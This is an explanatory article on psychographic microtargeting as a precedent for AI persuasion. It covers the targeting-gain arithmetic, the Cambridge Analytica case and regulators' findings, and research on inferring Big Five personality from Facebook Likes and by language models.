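# Psychographic microtargeting by political campaigns and advertisers as a precedent for AI influence

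## What is psychographic microtargeting, and why is it compared with AI influence?

Microtargeting means using data about a person to choose which message to send them, and both political campaigns and advertisers do it. In psychographic microtargeting, the data include psychological traits, such as how anxious or outgoing someone is, which the sender usually infers instead of asking about. The method became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that used the personal data of millions of Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. It now comes up regularly in arguments about artificial intelligence because an AI system that talks with someone every day could build a far more detailed model of that person than any campaign has had, and could write each message to suit them.

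Some commentators see the episode as an early, clumsy version of something AI will do well, while others see it as a false alarm and expect fears about AI persuasion to fade in the same way. They disagree about whether a more detailed model of each individual yields much more influence than a good broad message.

### What counts as microtargeting

The word "microtargeting" often covers two activities. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa distinguishes tailoring, which means writing a message to appeal to a particular audience, from targeting, which means delivering it only to that audience. The "micro" refers to the use of data about individuals. A campaign that picks households by postal code uses aggregate data, while one that picks them by each resident's gender or ethnicity is microtargeting.

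Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, adds the condition that something about the message, its source or its setting must be deliberately matched to something about the recipient. By this standard, a campaign that finds its likely supporters and sends them all the same reminder to vote has not targeted anyone. The distinction matters because finding the right people can help a campaign even when adjusting the message to them adds nothing.

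Psychographic microtargeting also needs a way to describe personality. Much of the research uses the Big Five, the standard personality scales in psychology: openness (curiosity, a taste for novelty), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth, readiness to trust) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low moods). Everyone has a score on all five, and most people score near the middle, so "introvert" and "extravert" are labels for ranges on a continuous scale. Psychologists normally get the scores from a questionnaire. A campaign cannot give one to every voter, which is why there is interest in guessing traits from online behaviour.

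A matched message suits the recipient's own level of a trait, and a mismatched message suits the opposite level. Druckman describes experiments by Zarouali and colleagues that used different political ads for introverts and extraverts. The introverts' ad either asked questions, while the extraverts' ad made assertions, or appealed to fear, while the extraverts' ad appealed to enthusiasm. An introvert who saw the enthusiastic ad had received a mismatched message.

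### From market research to social-media ads

Campaigns tailored their appeals to voters long before they had the data used in microtargeting. Druckman begins with Andrew Jackson's party workers, who went through Ohio in 1828 finding out who favoured him and escorted those voters to the polls. Harry Truman sent observers ahead to each stop of his 1948 train tour to learn about local worries before he spoke. By 1980, Ronald Reagan's team was using private polls to tailor his positions to different constituencies, with economic policies for high earners and social policies for born-again Christians.

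The psychological part of microtargeting came from consumer marketing. According to *VALS™ market research*, published by the research institute SRI International, SRI launched its Values and Lifestyles programme in 1978 after studying how American society had fragmented in the 1960s. Advertisers could use it to sort consumers by motive as well as by age and income. Because attitudes kept shifting, SRI relaunched the scheme in 1989 using psychological traits, which its team judged more stable than social trends or shared values. The founding claim was that traits and demographics together explain purchases better than demographics alone. This is the seller's own account of its product, and even if the claim is true, an ad written for a particular trait may not sell more.

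Politics took a different route, through public records. Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, recall that a decade or two earlier campaigns guessed a citizen's sympathies from party affiliation and the past results of the precinct, and guessed turnout from tags like "2 of 4 voter". Then a 2002 federal law, the Help America Vote Act, required states to keep electronic records of who had voted. Storage became cheap, and the national parties built databases on top of these voter files. From them analysts computed scores for each citizen: how likely the person was to vote or donate, how likely to support the candidate, and how likely to respond to a particular approach. The use of such scores rose dramatically after 2004, Nickerson and Rogers report. The responsiveness score comes closest to microtargeting in the full sense, and they describe it as difficult to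 get right. (Nickerson was in a position to know, having directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign.)

Very little of this was psychographic. Data on magazine subscriptions or car purchases were expensive, covered few people, and mostly added nothing once analysts knew how someone had behaved in earlier elections. Hersh examined the campaign databases directly for *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) and found the same dependence on public records. Obama's campaigns could target voters under twenty-five, including those in rural Ohio, because nearly every state makes a registered voter's age public. They did not phone people for being liberal or for opposing foreign wars, because no record listed those people and the campaigns had no other data that identified them well.

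Social media seemed to lift that limit. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* sets out the industry's premise that extensive data on what people do online should predict what they will buy and how they will vote better than the postcodes, subscriptions and property types that parties used before. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2025), written by early 2018, treats this premise as an assumption. It gives one company's example of an audience on offer, fathers aged 35 to 44 in Texas who frequent gun-enthusiast websites, and notes that Cambridge Analytica claimed to have up to 5,000 data points on more than 230 million American voters.

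Psychographic targeting used proxies for personality, meaning observable interests or habits that tend to go with a trait. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) credits Matz and colleagues with the first experimental test of ads that used proxies to reach people low in extraversion or high in openness. The digital director of Trump's campaign told a reporter that such targeting was what commercial advertisers already did, but with fancier names.

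### Why the history serves as a guide to AI

A language model is an AI system that has learned from text how to write and hold conversations. It can do both parts of a microtargeter's job, inferring something about a person and writing a message to suit them. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues (2024) warn that combining the two could produce a "manipulation machine" that targets individual vulnerabilities without human input. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), personalised persuasion at scale could be "a dramatic force multiplier" if it becomes feasible.

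The force-multiplier argument conflates making persuasion cheaper with making it more effective. Software could replace much of the advertising that campaigns now pay for and the door-knocking they depend on volunteers to do, which would matter even if each message worked no better than before. The argument also claims that a system with a personal connection to its user would persuade more effectively, and the record of microtargeting helps in assessing that claim.

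Nobody can experiment on AI systems that do not exist yet, so people reason from a reference class, which is a set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one. For example, someone planning a kitchen renovation can estimate how long it will take by asking how long their neighbours' renovations took, rather than by studying the builder's schedule. This can be a useful check on both optimism and alarm, provided the past cases are reasonably similar to the new one.

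Microtargeting is an appealing comparison for AI influence because the sender follows the same steps (gathering data on a person, inferring something from it, and picking a message), it raised much the same hopes and fears, and researchers have since measured how well those steps work. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) compares early results on messages from language models with older findings that microtargeted messages rarely beat the single most persuasive message. It suggests that AI-tailored political messaging may currently be less transformative than people have feared.

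Evidence since then has not settled the disagreement. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) cites work in which tailored messages beat generic ones, which are written without information about the individual recipient. It also cites large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic message. These results can all be correct because the studies compare tailoring with different things.

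### Treatment effects and the targeting gain

The treatment effect of a message is the difference it makes compared with not receiving it. Researchers usually state it in percentage points. If 40 percent of people who saw no ad support a policy, and 43 percent of those who saw one do, the effect is 3 points. (Relative to the original 40 percent that is a rise of 7.5 percent, which sounds better in a sales pitch.)

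The difference between the two groups shows the ad's effect only if the groups were alike to begin with. Random assignment lets chance decide who sees the ad, so the young, the anxious and the already convinced end up in both groups in roughly equal shares. On a platform such as Facebook, however, an algorithm picks the viewers of each ad, so a gap in results between two ads may reflect who saw them, an error known as the delivery confound.

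Jacobs-Harukawa's own experiment, which ran online on 28 October 2020, had a milder problem of the same kind. The first 1,500 respondents saw one of five anti-Biden ads at random. The next 900 saw whichever ad a model, trained on the first batch, predicted would hurt Joe Biden most. Respondents' group therefore depended on when they arrived rather than on chance. This leaves modest doubt about the comparison, since the changeover took less than an hour and statistical checks showed no systematic difference between the groups.

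Targeting can only work where the same message affects different people differently, which is called effect heterogeneity. For example, a campaign might have two messages for a population made up of two equal groups. Message A moves the first group by 4 points and the second by 1. Message B moves the first group by 1 point and the second by 3.

| What people receive | First group | Second group | Average effect |
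|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Message B for everyone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A or B at random | 2.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| The message that works best on them | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| The message that works worst on them | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best single message is A, at 2.5 points. Perfect targeting yields 3.5. The targeting gain is the difference between them, here 1 point. In general, if *e(m, i)* is the effect of message *m* on person *i*:

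targeting gain = average over people of [the largest *e(m, i)* over messages] − largest over messages of [the average *e(m, i)* over people]

This quantity cannot be negative, since a person's best message works at least as well on them as the message sent to everyone. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the related observation about AI that personalisation gives the writer strictly more freedom than a generic message does, so whether it can help is not the most interesting question. How much it helps and how much the sender has to know are more interesting. A sender who guesses badly can do worse than the best single message. With the numbers above, the sender has to guess people's groups correctly more than 60 percent of the time for sorting them to beat sending A to everyone.

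Suppose two researchers study this campaign. One compares targeted messages with mismatched ones and reports that targeting works 3.5 times as well. The other compares targeted messages with sending everyone message A and reports that targeting works 1.4 times as well. Both calculations are correct, but the choice of comparison changes how effective targeting appears. A campaign deciding whether to pay for personal data should use the 1.4 figure, because no sensible campaign would deliberately send mismatched messages.

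A random ad is an intermediate baseline, and targeting can beat it for two reasons. In the table, targeting beats random allocation by 1.25 points, but a quarter of a point of that comes from noticing that A is the stronger message. Jacobs-Harukawa calls this part "better advertisements" and the rest "better allocations", and points out that a focus group can find the better advertisement without large amounts of individual data. In the 2020 experiment, among unaligned respondents who had not yet voted, intent to vote for Biden was 7.1 points lower under targeting than under random allocation. Jacobs-Harukawa attributes 98 percent of this effect to allocation. However, the group numbered 586 people, and partisans showed no significant effect.

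Real data can show the same spread as the invented numbers. Druckman reports an experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which targeted ads had about 70 percent more effect than the best single ad and 200 percent more than an arbitrary one. Druckman considers it unsettled which comparison such studies should use, and this disagreement helps explain some direct contradictions in the literature. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) describes the persuasive benefits of microtargeting as "well-established". But David Rand, who worked on the Tappin experiment, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works" (*Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, 2023).

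Carrella and colleagues compared targeted with non-targeted messages. Rand also tested whether targeting by several attributes works better than targeting by one. In his data, choosing the ad by one attribute, such as party, beat the best single ad, but adding more attributes brought no further improvement. Additional attributes did help in at least one consumer setting. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* compares messages about efficient light bulbs on a scale of energy intensity, where lower is better. Choosing messages by twenty facts about each consumer improved on the best uniform message by 0.04 (1.84 against 1.88), while choosing by only ten facts improved on it by 0.01.

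## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and did it change votes?

Cambridge Analytica told campaigns that thousands of facts about each voter, especially psychological ones, would make their messages far more persuasive. The evidence is much stronger for some parts than others of the popular account, in which the company took Facebook data, used it to infer voters' personalities, and so swung an election. Regulators established that the company misused data. It also used personality profiles for at least one presidential candidate, though the people involved disagree about how far the profiles drew on Facebook data and whether Donald Trump's campaign used them. Nobody has measured whether the profiles changed anyone's vote.

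### How the company got the data

Cambridge Analytica was the American arm of SCL Group, a British firm that ran influence campaigns for politicians and armed forces. According to the magazine Mother Jones, the hedge-fund billionaire Robert Mercer and his daughter Rebekah agreed in 2013 to invest a reported $15 million in Cambridge Analytica. Steve Bannon, later Trump's chief strategist, joined the board, and Alexander Nix of SCL became chief executive.

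The fullest official account of what they did next comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Phillips, treated the facts as undisputed because Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt and never answered the complaint. According to the opinion, Nix and his colleagues learned in late 2013 or early 2014 that researchers at Cambridge University could predict people's Big Five traits from the public pages they had "liked" on Facebook. SCL wanted to sell such predictions to American campaigns.

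Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university, later described the negotiations to the British Parliament. According to *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (Kogan, 2018), his colleague David Stillwell had a large collection of Facebook personality data but would not hand it over, because he had told his users it was for academic work. Stillwell and another researcher, Michal Kosinski, then asked for $500,000 to work on the models. SCL thought this was too much for something commercially unproven, and Kogan took on the whole job.

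Kogan already had an app registered with Facebook, which made him an attractive partner. Facebook at the time let an app collect data about the friends of anyone who logged in, even if those friends had never used the app. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, but it gave existing apps another year. On 4 June 2014 Kogan's newly formed company, Global Science Research (GSR), signed a contract with SCL to collect Facebook profiles in eleven states, score the personalities of the people in them, and match those people to voter records.

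That summer the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans to answer questions for a few dollars each. During the survey, the app asked for access to their Facebook accounts. Half of them refused at first, so Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added a promise that the app would not download their names or any other identifiable information. But it collected each person's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile. The FTC found that the promise had deceived users.

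Kogan now had survey answers and a list of likes for each survey taker, and he trained an algorithm to predict personality from the likes alone. This let him score their friends, who had likes but had not taken the survey. He generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score. He and SCL then matched people to voter files by details such as name, date of birth and location, and SCL got the records back with personality scores attached. Phillips counted 250,000 to 270,000 app users in the United States and 50 to 65 million of their friends, or about two hundred friends for every person who had consented. At least 30 million were identifiable American consumers. In 2015 GSR extended the work to the other 39 states and told SCL which of about 500 chosen pages each person had liked.

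Popular accounts feature a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife". Phillips and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2020), use that name for the app that harvested the data. Kogan says the quiz came later in 2014, after the data had been collected, that only a few hundred people used it, and that none of its data went to SCL. The disagreement is mostly about the name, since Phillips, like Kogan, describes paid survey takers.

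Kogan's terms of service did tell users that GSR could sell their data. Christopher Wylie, research director at SCL and Cambridge Analytica until late 2014 and the whistleblower who later took the story to the press, rejects this as a defence. A user may have consented for himself, Wylie, in *A Response to Misstatements in Relation to Cambridge Analytica*, argues, but the law does not let him consent for his friends. (By Kogan's account Wylie had supplied those terms himself, and Wylie's own company, Eunoia, received a fuller copy of the data than SCL did.)

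### What the campaigns did with the profiles

Ted Cruz, the Texas senator, used the profiles in his run for the Republican nomination. The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that by December 2015 the company had surveyed more than 150,000 households and scored individuals on the Big Five. It eventually billed Cruz's campaign more than $5.8 million, according to a later Texas Tribune article. NHPR's *What Did Cambridge Analytica Do During The 2016 Election?* quotes Nix describing the method to American public radio in February 2016. He said his staff gave a 120-question survey to hundreds of thousands of people, combined the answers with voter records and online activity, and estimated everyone else's personality from people who resembled them in the data. So Kogan was not the company's only source of personality scores, and a Cruz voter's profile may not have come from Facebook.

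Internal memos obtained by Mother Jones divided possible Cruz voters into four types, including "timid traditionalists" and "temperamental" people. Cruz's positions stayed the same for every type, and only the presentation changed. For example, the message for timid traditionalists was that abolishing the IRS would "restore order", with a picture of a family enjoying a quiet moment. Temperamental voters got a picture of a young man tossing away his tax return and reaching for his motorbike key. Nix liked to illustrate the idea with ads about guns. The Outline describes two of his samples. The one for anxious and conscientious people showed a burglar's hand smashing a window, and the one for agreeable people who valued tradition showed a man and a child shooting ducks at sunset.

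Cruz won the Iowa caucuses in February 2016, and Nix took credit, saying Cruz had been in single digits before the company came along. But Cruz was already polling at 28 percent when the profiling began on 1 December, Mother Jones reports, and he stayed between 23 and 32 percent until the vote. The profiling could still have had a small effect, since nobody knows where Cruz would have stood without it.

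Much of the tailored messaging may never have reached voters as intended. Detrow, a reporter who went door to door with Cruz volunteers in New Hampshire and South Carolina, found some of them ignoring the tailored scripts. Two weeks before the South Carolina primary, Cruz's data team discovered that the company had gone seven months without updating the voter database behind its models, so the database was missing 70,000 people the campaign should have been targeting. Cruz came third in that primary, and his campaign then stopped using the profiling.

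An earlier job had gone worse. In 2013 a conservative group in Virginia paid SCL $100,000 for a list of suburban women who usually voted Democratic but might switch. Canvassers found that the women already supported the Republican, and another firm's analysis found that the list consisted of die-hard Republicans. The Mother Jones account relies heavily on former clients and rival consultants, who had reasons to belittle the company, but what the canvassers found is more than opinion.

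After Cruz dropped out, Cambridge Analytica worked for Trump, and accounts of what it did for him conflict. Nix told an undercover television reporter that his company had done "all the data, all the analytics, all the targeting". Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital campaign, said of psychographics, "I just don't think it works." He said that $5 million of the $5.9 million the campaign paid the company went on a single purchase of television time, which the company bungled. A source close to the operation told public radio that it never used psychological profiling. The company's staff worked on raising money online, reaching undecided voters and getting supporters to the polls. People from both the Cruz and Trump campaigns said they never used the Facebook data, although one former Cruz staffer told Mother Jones that he could still build models with it well after Facebook had ordered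 its deletion.

The company's explanation was that it had joined Trump too late to update its personality models. Wylie finds this absurd because personality lasts, so the scores would have needed no more updating than voters' gender. He adds that the company first trained all its models, including those for party and turnout, on Kogan's data, so a campaign could have benefited from that data without using it directly. These are reasonable arguments that the profiles could have been used. But Wylie left in late 2014, and he says in his *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2018) that he never worked directly on the company's American campaigns.

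In the same statement, Wylie told the senators that the company looked for "mental and emotional vulnerabilities" and tried to activate neuroticism, paranoia and racial bias in narrow groups of people. He also said it offered "voter disengagement" aimed at African Americans, though he had only seen this service in internal documents and had not worked on it. Researchers have since studied whether ads meant to discourage voting lowered turnout in 2016.

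### What the Information Commissioner found

The ICO could check these stories better than anyone else outside the company. Its staff reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents to reconstruct how SCL and Cambridge Analytica had used personal data. Their reconstruction had gaps because some of the devices were encrypted or damaged and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, reported the results to Parliament in a letter of 2 October 2020.

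Denham had no complete list of datasets against which to check the company's claim of 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, but she could name many of those it held in September 2015. The main ones with a count for each person were these:

| Dataset | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| National voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
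| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

Someone who appeared in all five datasets would have had about 4,130 data points, 10 of them psychographic. None of the datasets covered 230 million people. Denham concluded that the claim may have been an exaggeration. Wylie says many of the commercial fields had an entry for only 2 to 5 percent of voters, so a "5,000-point" profile was mostly blank.

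The software was ordinary too. SCL's analysts downloaded free, widely used code libraries, tried several kinds of model on each dataset and kept whichever predicted best, which is standard practice in data science. They added Kogan's scores to the voter and consumer data they already held, and computed further scores for partisanship and other traits. They then looked for groups of similar people to whom a campaign could send ads. Denham saw no sign of proprietary technology. This counts against the idea that SCL had a secret weapon, but it does not show that the method failed, because standard software can work very well.

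Her more damaging finding was that the models had some success with people whose data had gone into building them, but their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". A model can pick up accidental patterns among the people it learns from, and these do not carry over to anyone else. A campaign needs predictions for people it has never surveyed, which is nearly everyone. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 30 million people with Kogan's scores could have taken his survey. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between the company's public statements and what it was doing.

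Denham suspected that some of Kogan's data had been used in the 2016 US presidential race, but she could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used it. She concluded that nobody could have used the data Kogan shared with SCL in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, because it concerned American voters. She also found that the company had no involvement in the referendum beyond early enquiries, which included some analysis of UK Independence Party membership data.

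Several British commentators took the letter as an exoneration. Ian Lucas, a former MP who had sat on the parliamentary committee investigating the affair, disagreed. Lucas (2020) points out in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* that the committee had been promised a full report but got a letter of limited scope. He also thought the letter too readily accepted the word of AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that had worked for SCL and several pro-Brexit groups, even though Canada's privacy regulator had found the company's handling of consent inadequate. Lucas is right that the letter confirmed the misuse of Facebook data, but he also says it confirmed that the data supported Trump's election, which goes further than Denham's suspicion.

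Regulators fined Facebook $5 billion in the United States and £500,000 in Britain. SCL was fined £18,000 for defying an ICO order, and Nix received a seven-year ban from directing British companies. Lawmakers have since restricted political microtargeting itself, most directly in an EU regulation that took full effect in October 2025. Online political advertisers may now use personal data to target people in the EU only if those people supplied the data and explicitly agreed to that use, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as religion or political opinions.

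### How bad were the scores?

Kogan himself told Parliament in April 2018 that his scores were right on all five personality traits for about 1 percent of people and wrong on all five for about 6 percent. He said they were more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than assuming that everyone is average on every trait. His figures deserve some caution because he had good reason at the time to make the data sound harmless.

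Even if Kogan's description of the scores is accurate, they could still be useful. Suppose the true and predicted scores on a trait both have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average squared error of the predictions is then 2 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. Random guesses with the same spread would give 2, and calling everyone average would give 1, so these hypothetical predictions fit Kogan's description. Yet if the scores follow a bell curve and a campaign picks the tenth of people with the highest predictions, about 71 percent of them will be above average on the trait, compared with 50 percent of a random tenth.

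Some data scientists made the same point without the arithmetic in the BBC's *Reality Check*: an advertiser looks for people at the extremes of a trait, so accuracy across the whole population matters less. Scores like these could give a campaign a somewhat more anxious audience for the burglar ad. They could not reveal the mind of an individual voter, which is what Nix was selling. (In one talk he put a single persuadable Iowan on the screen, complete with personality scores and a likely interest in gun rights. The man lived in North Carolina.)

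A campaign could also have found that audience more easily with Facebook's own advertising tools. In his American evidence, *Testimony of Dr Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan says that these tools were a far more effective way to reach people by personality, and that there was "almost no chance" his data could have helped a campaign. An article in the New York Review of Books likewise attributes Facebook's real influence on the election to the Trump campaign's legal use of those tools.

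Campaigns can also lose votes by guessing wrong about voters. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist whose 2015 book examined campaign databases, told the US Senate that campaigns' predictions of which voters are Black or Hispanic are wrong 25 to 30 percent of the time. Personality should be harder to predict, because it is less stable and only weakly related to the available data. *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (Hersh, 2018) describes experiments he ran with a colleague in which voters punished candidates for ads meant for a different group, often by enough to cancel what the candidates gained from correctly aimed ads. The ads in those experiments appealed to identities such as race and religion, though, and an outgoing person may never notice that an ad was written for introverts. In follow-up answers to the committee, Hersh (2018) accepted that the harm probably depends on the ad and on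 how sensitive the trait is.

### Why nobody knows whether votes changed

When British MPs asked Wylie for evidence that the company's work had affected the referendum, he compared it to doping in the Olympics, where an athlete who gets caught loses the medal regardless of how much the drug helped. *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled* (Clarke, 2020) calls this reply evasive. The comparison is a good argument for punishing the company, but it doesn't show whether the company's work changed votes.

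To find out whether its targeting changed votes, the company would have had to randomly assign voters to ads matched to their personality, the campaign's best ordinary ad or no ad, and then compare how they voted, or at least how they said they would vote. The difference between the first two groups would be the gain from targeting, which the company was charging for. Hersh knew of no such experiment that Cambridge Analytica or Facebook had made public. No one can reconstruct one afterwards, because the ballot is secret and even the ICO, which had the company's servers, could not establish which ads had used which data.

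The election results can't settle whether Cambridge Analytica changed votes. Brittany Kaiser, the company's former business development director, said it had turned states from blue to red by bombarding persuadable people in the right precincts. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so an effect far too small for any poll to detect could have decided the election. But the same is true of many other things that happened that year, so the narrow margin is no reason to credit the company in particular.

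Without a measurement of the effect, the case rests on general knowledge of how campaigns work, most of which suggests the effect was small. Hersh describes the links between Facebook likes and personality, and between personality and political behaviour, as weak. Even a real correlation may add nothing to public records. Boat owners lean Republican, for example, but a campaign can already predict that from their age, race and neighbourhood. Hersh also objects that Nix counted people as persuadable if they were likely to vote and the campaign did not know for whom, which is weak evidence that they could be persuaded. The white working-class voters widely credited with Trump's victory were also among the Americans least likely to use Facebook.

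Hersh does think Facebook data is useful for mobilisation (getting existing supporters to vote). Many states do not record party membership, so voters' self-described politics on Facebook would help a campaign identify its supporters there. That would be valuable, but it would not involve psychology or changing voters' minds.

Wylie answers the sceptics by citing published research on profiling and mass persuasion. That research can show that a method is plausible, but it did not test Cambridge Analytica's models on its clients' voters. Hersh points out that Wylie, as research director, was the person most likely to have validation studies or experimental results, and he produced none. The company did not advertise any proof either, which suggests it had none, since a firm selling persuasion would have had every reason to publicise it. Kevin Munger, a political scientist at Pennsylvania State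 University, told Clarke that many in his field had long considered Cambridge Analytica "snake oil".

Hersh doubted that Cambridge Analytica had manipulated voters in a way that affected the election, but he attached "a high degree of uncertainty" to that view and asked that independent researchers get access to Facebook's records of who had seen which ads. He told the senators that even if the company had failed, new firms would try harder.

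## How accurately can personality be read from online behaviour?

Computers can guess personality from Facebook Likes or ordinary writing better than chance, but they get many individuals wrong. Their guesses usually correlate at about 0.3 to 0.4 with people's scores on a personality questionnaire. Some recent studies of language models report higher correlations, mostly when people were answering questions meant to bring out their personality. Other studies report much lower ones.

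### How a trait predictor works

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel built the best-known predictor of this kind in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), part of the Cambridge research that attracted SCL. Their 58,466 American volunteers had used myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered psychological tests. Most had taken a 20-question Big Five test, and the model was trained to predict their scores.

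The researchers then made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked, such as bands, brands and TV shows. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the thing and 0 if not. The average person had only 170 Likes, so nearly every cell was 0.

A table that wide and empty is hard to work with, but many of its columns overlap, since someone who likes one heavy-metal band probably likes others. A standard technique called singular-value decomposition compressed it to 100 columns, each summarising a pattern of Likes that tend to go together. The model then predicted each trait with a weighted sum:

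predicted score = *a* + *b*₁*C*₁ + *b*₂*C*₂ + … + *b*₁₀₀*C*₁₀₀

Here the *C*s are the person's values in the 100 columns, and the computer calculates the weights (*a* and the *b*s) that best reproduce the known questionnaire scores.

To guard against accidental patterns, the researchers tested the model on people whose data had not been used to fit it. They split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the model on nine, predicted the scores of the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted the scores of every group. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. Age was much easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.75.

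The study also reported that the model could tell Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases". This means that, given one random Democrat and one random Republican, it correctly told which was which 85 percent of the time, not that it would label 85 percent of individual voters correctly.

### What a correlation of 0.4 means in practice

Suppose a campaign tries to reach outgoing people by picking everyone whose predicted extraversion is above average. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the true scores, and both are normally distributed, about 63% of the people it picks will be more extraverted than average, compared with 50% if it picked at random.

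Put both scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume they follow bell curves. A person's true score *T* is then

*T* = 0.4*P* + 0.917*E*

where *P* is the predicted score and *E* is everything the prediction misses. (The 0.917 is √(1 − 0.4²), which keeps the spread of *T* at 1.) Now plot everyone on a chart, with *P* running across and *E* running up. The points form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre.

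People with above-average predictions fill the right half of the cloud, which spans 180 degrees. People who are truly above average fill a half tilted from the first by about 66.4 degrees, the angle whose cosine is 0.4. The two halves overlap in a wedge of 180 − 66.4 = 113.6 degrees, so 113.6 / 180, or 63 percent, of the campaign's picks are truly above average.

For any correlation *r*, the same reasoning gives a share of ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians:

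| Correlation | Share of "above average" predictions that are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

Out of 1,000 people the campaign picks as outgoing, about 370 are more introverted than average, compared with 500 if it picked at random. If it picked only the tenth of people with the highest predicted extraversion, 77 percent of them would be more extraverted than average, though only 27 percent would belong to the most extraverted tenth of the population.

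### "Better than friends"

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared personality judgments made by computers with those made by people who knew the subjects, 86,220 volunteers who had taken a 100-question personality test. Predictions from Facebook Likes had an average correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. Stanford University (2015) announced that a computer could predict someone's personality more accurately than most of their friends and family, and that only a spouse came close.

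By the formula above, the friends' correlation of 0.49 means that 66 percent of "above average" judgments are right, and the computer's 0.56 means that 69 percent are. The computer therefore judged about three more people in every hundred correctly. The comparison also favoured the computer. "Accurate" meant agreeing with the volunteer's own questionnaire, and the model had learned from thousands of completed questionnaires which Likes go with which answers. The friends had no such training and filled in a much shorter form.

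A friend also knows things that five trait scores leave out, such as what you are worried about this month and whose advice you take. Someone trying to change your mind would probably find these more useful than your extraversion score. The study didn't test who was better at judging them.

The 0.56 is also high for this kind of research. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) pooled the results of earlier studies and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Accuracy improved when a model combined several kinds of data and included demographics. For Facebook data alone, *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* gives an average correlation of 0.34. The 2015 figure may be higher partly because that study's long questionnaire gave more precise scores, which a model can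 match more closely than noisy ones.

### From Likes to conversations

Instead of fitting weights to thousands of questionnaires, a researcher can now ask a language model to estimate a writer's traits from some text, which is known as zero-shot prediction. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did this with Facebook status updates and reached an average correlation of 0.29. That is slightly below the pooled figures for purpose-built models, but this approach required no training data.

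Later models have not been steadily more accurate. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro inferred personality from the Facebook posts of 1,214 people, and most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.2. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-5-Mini, on transcripts of interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The best correlation for any trait was 0.25. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them the whole interview (about 3,000 words on average) instead of the first 100 or 1,000 words helped much.

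Zhu and colleagues may have made the task unnecessarily hard. Before giving the models the transcripts, they removed punctuation and a standard list of common words that includes "I", "do" and "not", so "I do not like parties" would become "like parties". Their questionnaire also had only two questions per trait. But *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) also found limited agreement between models' inferences and measured traits, even after fine-tuning (further training on the task).

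The better results come from more revealing text. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models read people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' average scores agreed with self-reports better than any single model's scores did. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, give the correlation for the streams of thought as 0.415 and also cite a fine-tuned model that reached 0.53 on 904 people's answers to open-ended questions.

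Some of the publicity for Wright's study revived the claim from 2015. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* says that AI could judge people's personalities at least as accurately as those closest to them. Further down, it notes that the study, which had just over 160 participants, did not test AI against friends or family. The comparison was with figures from other research.

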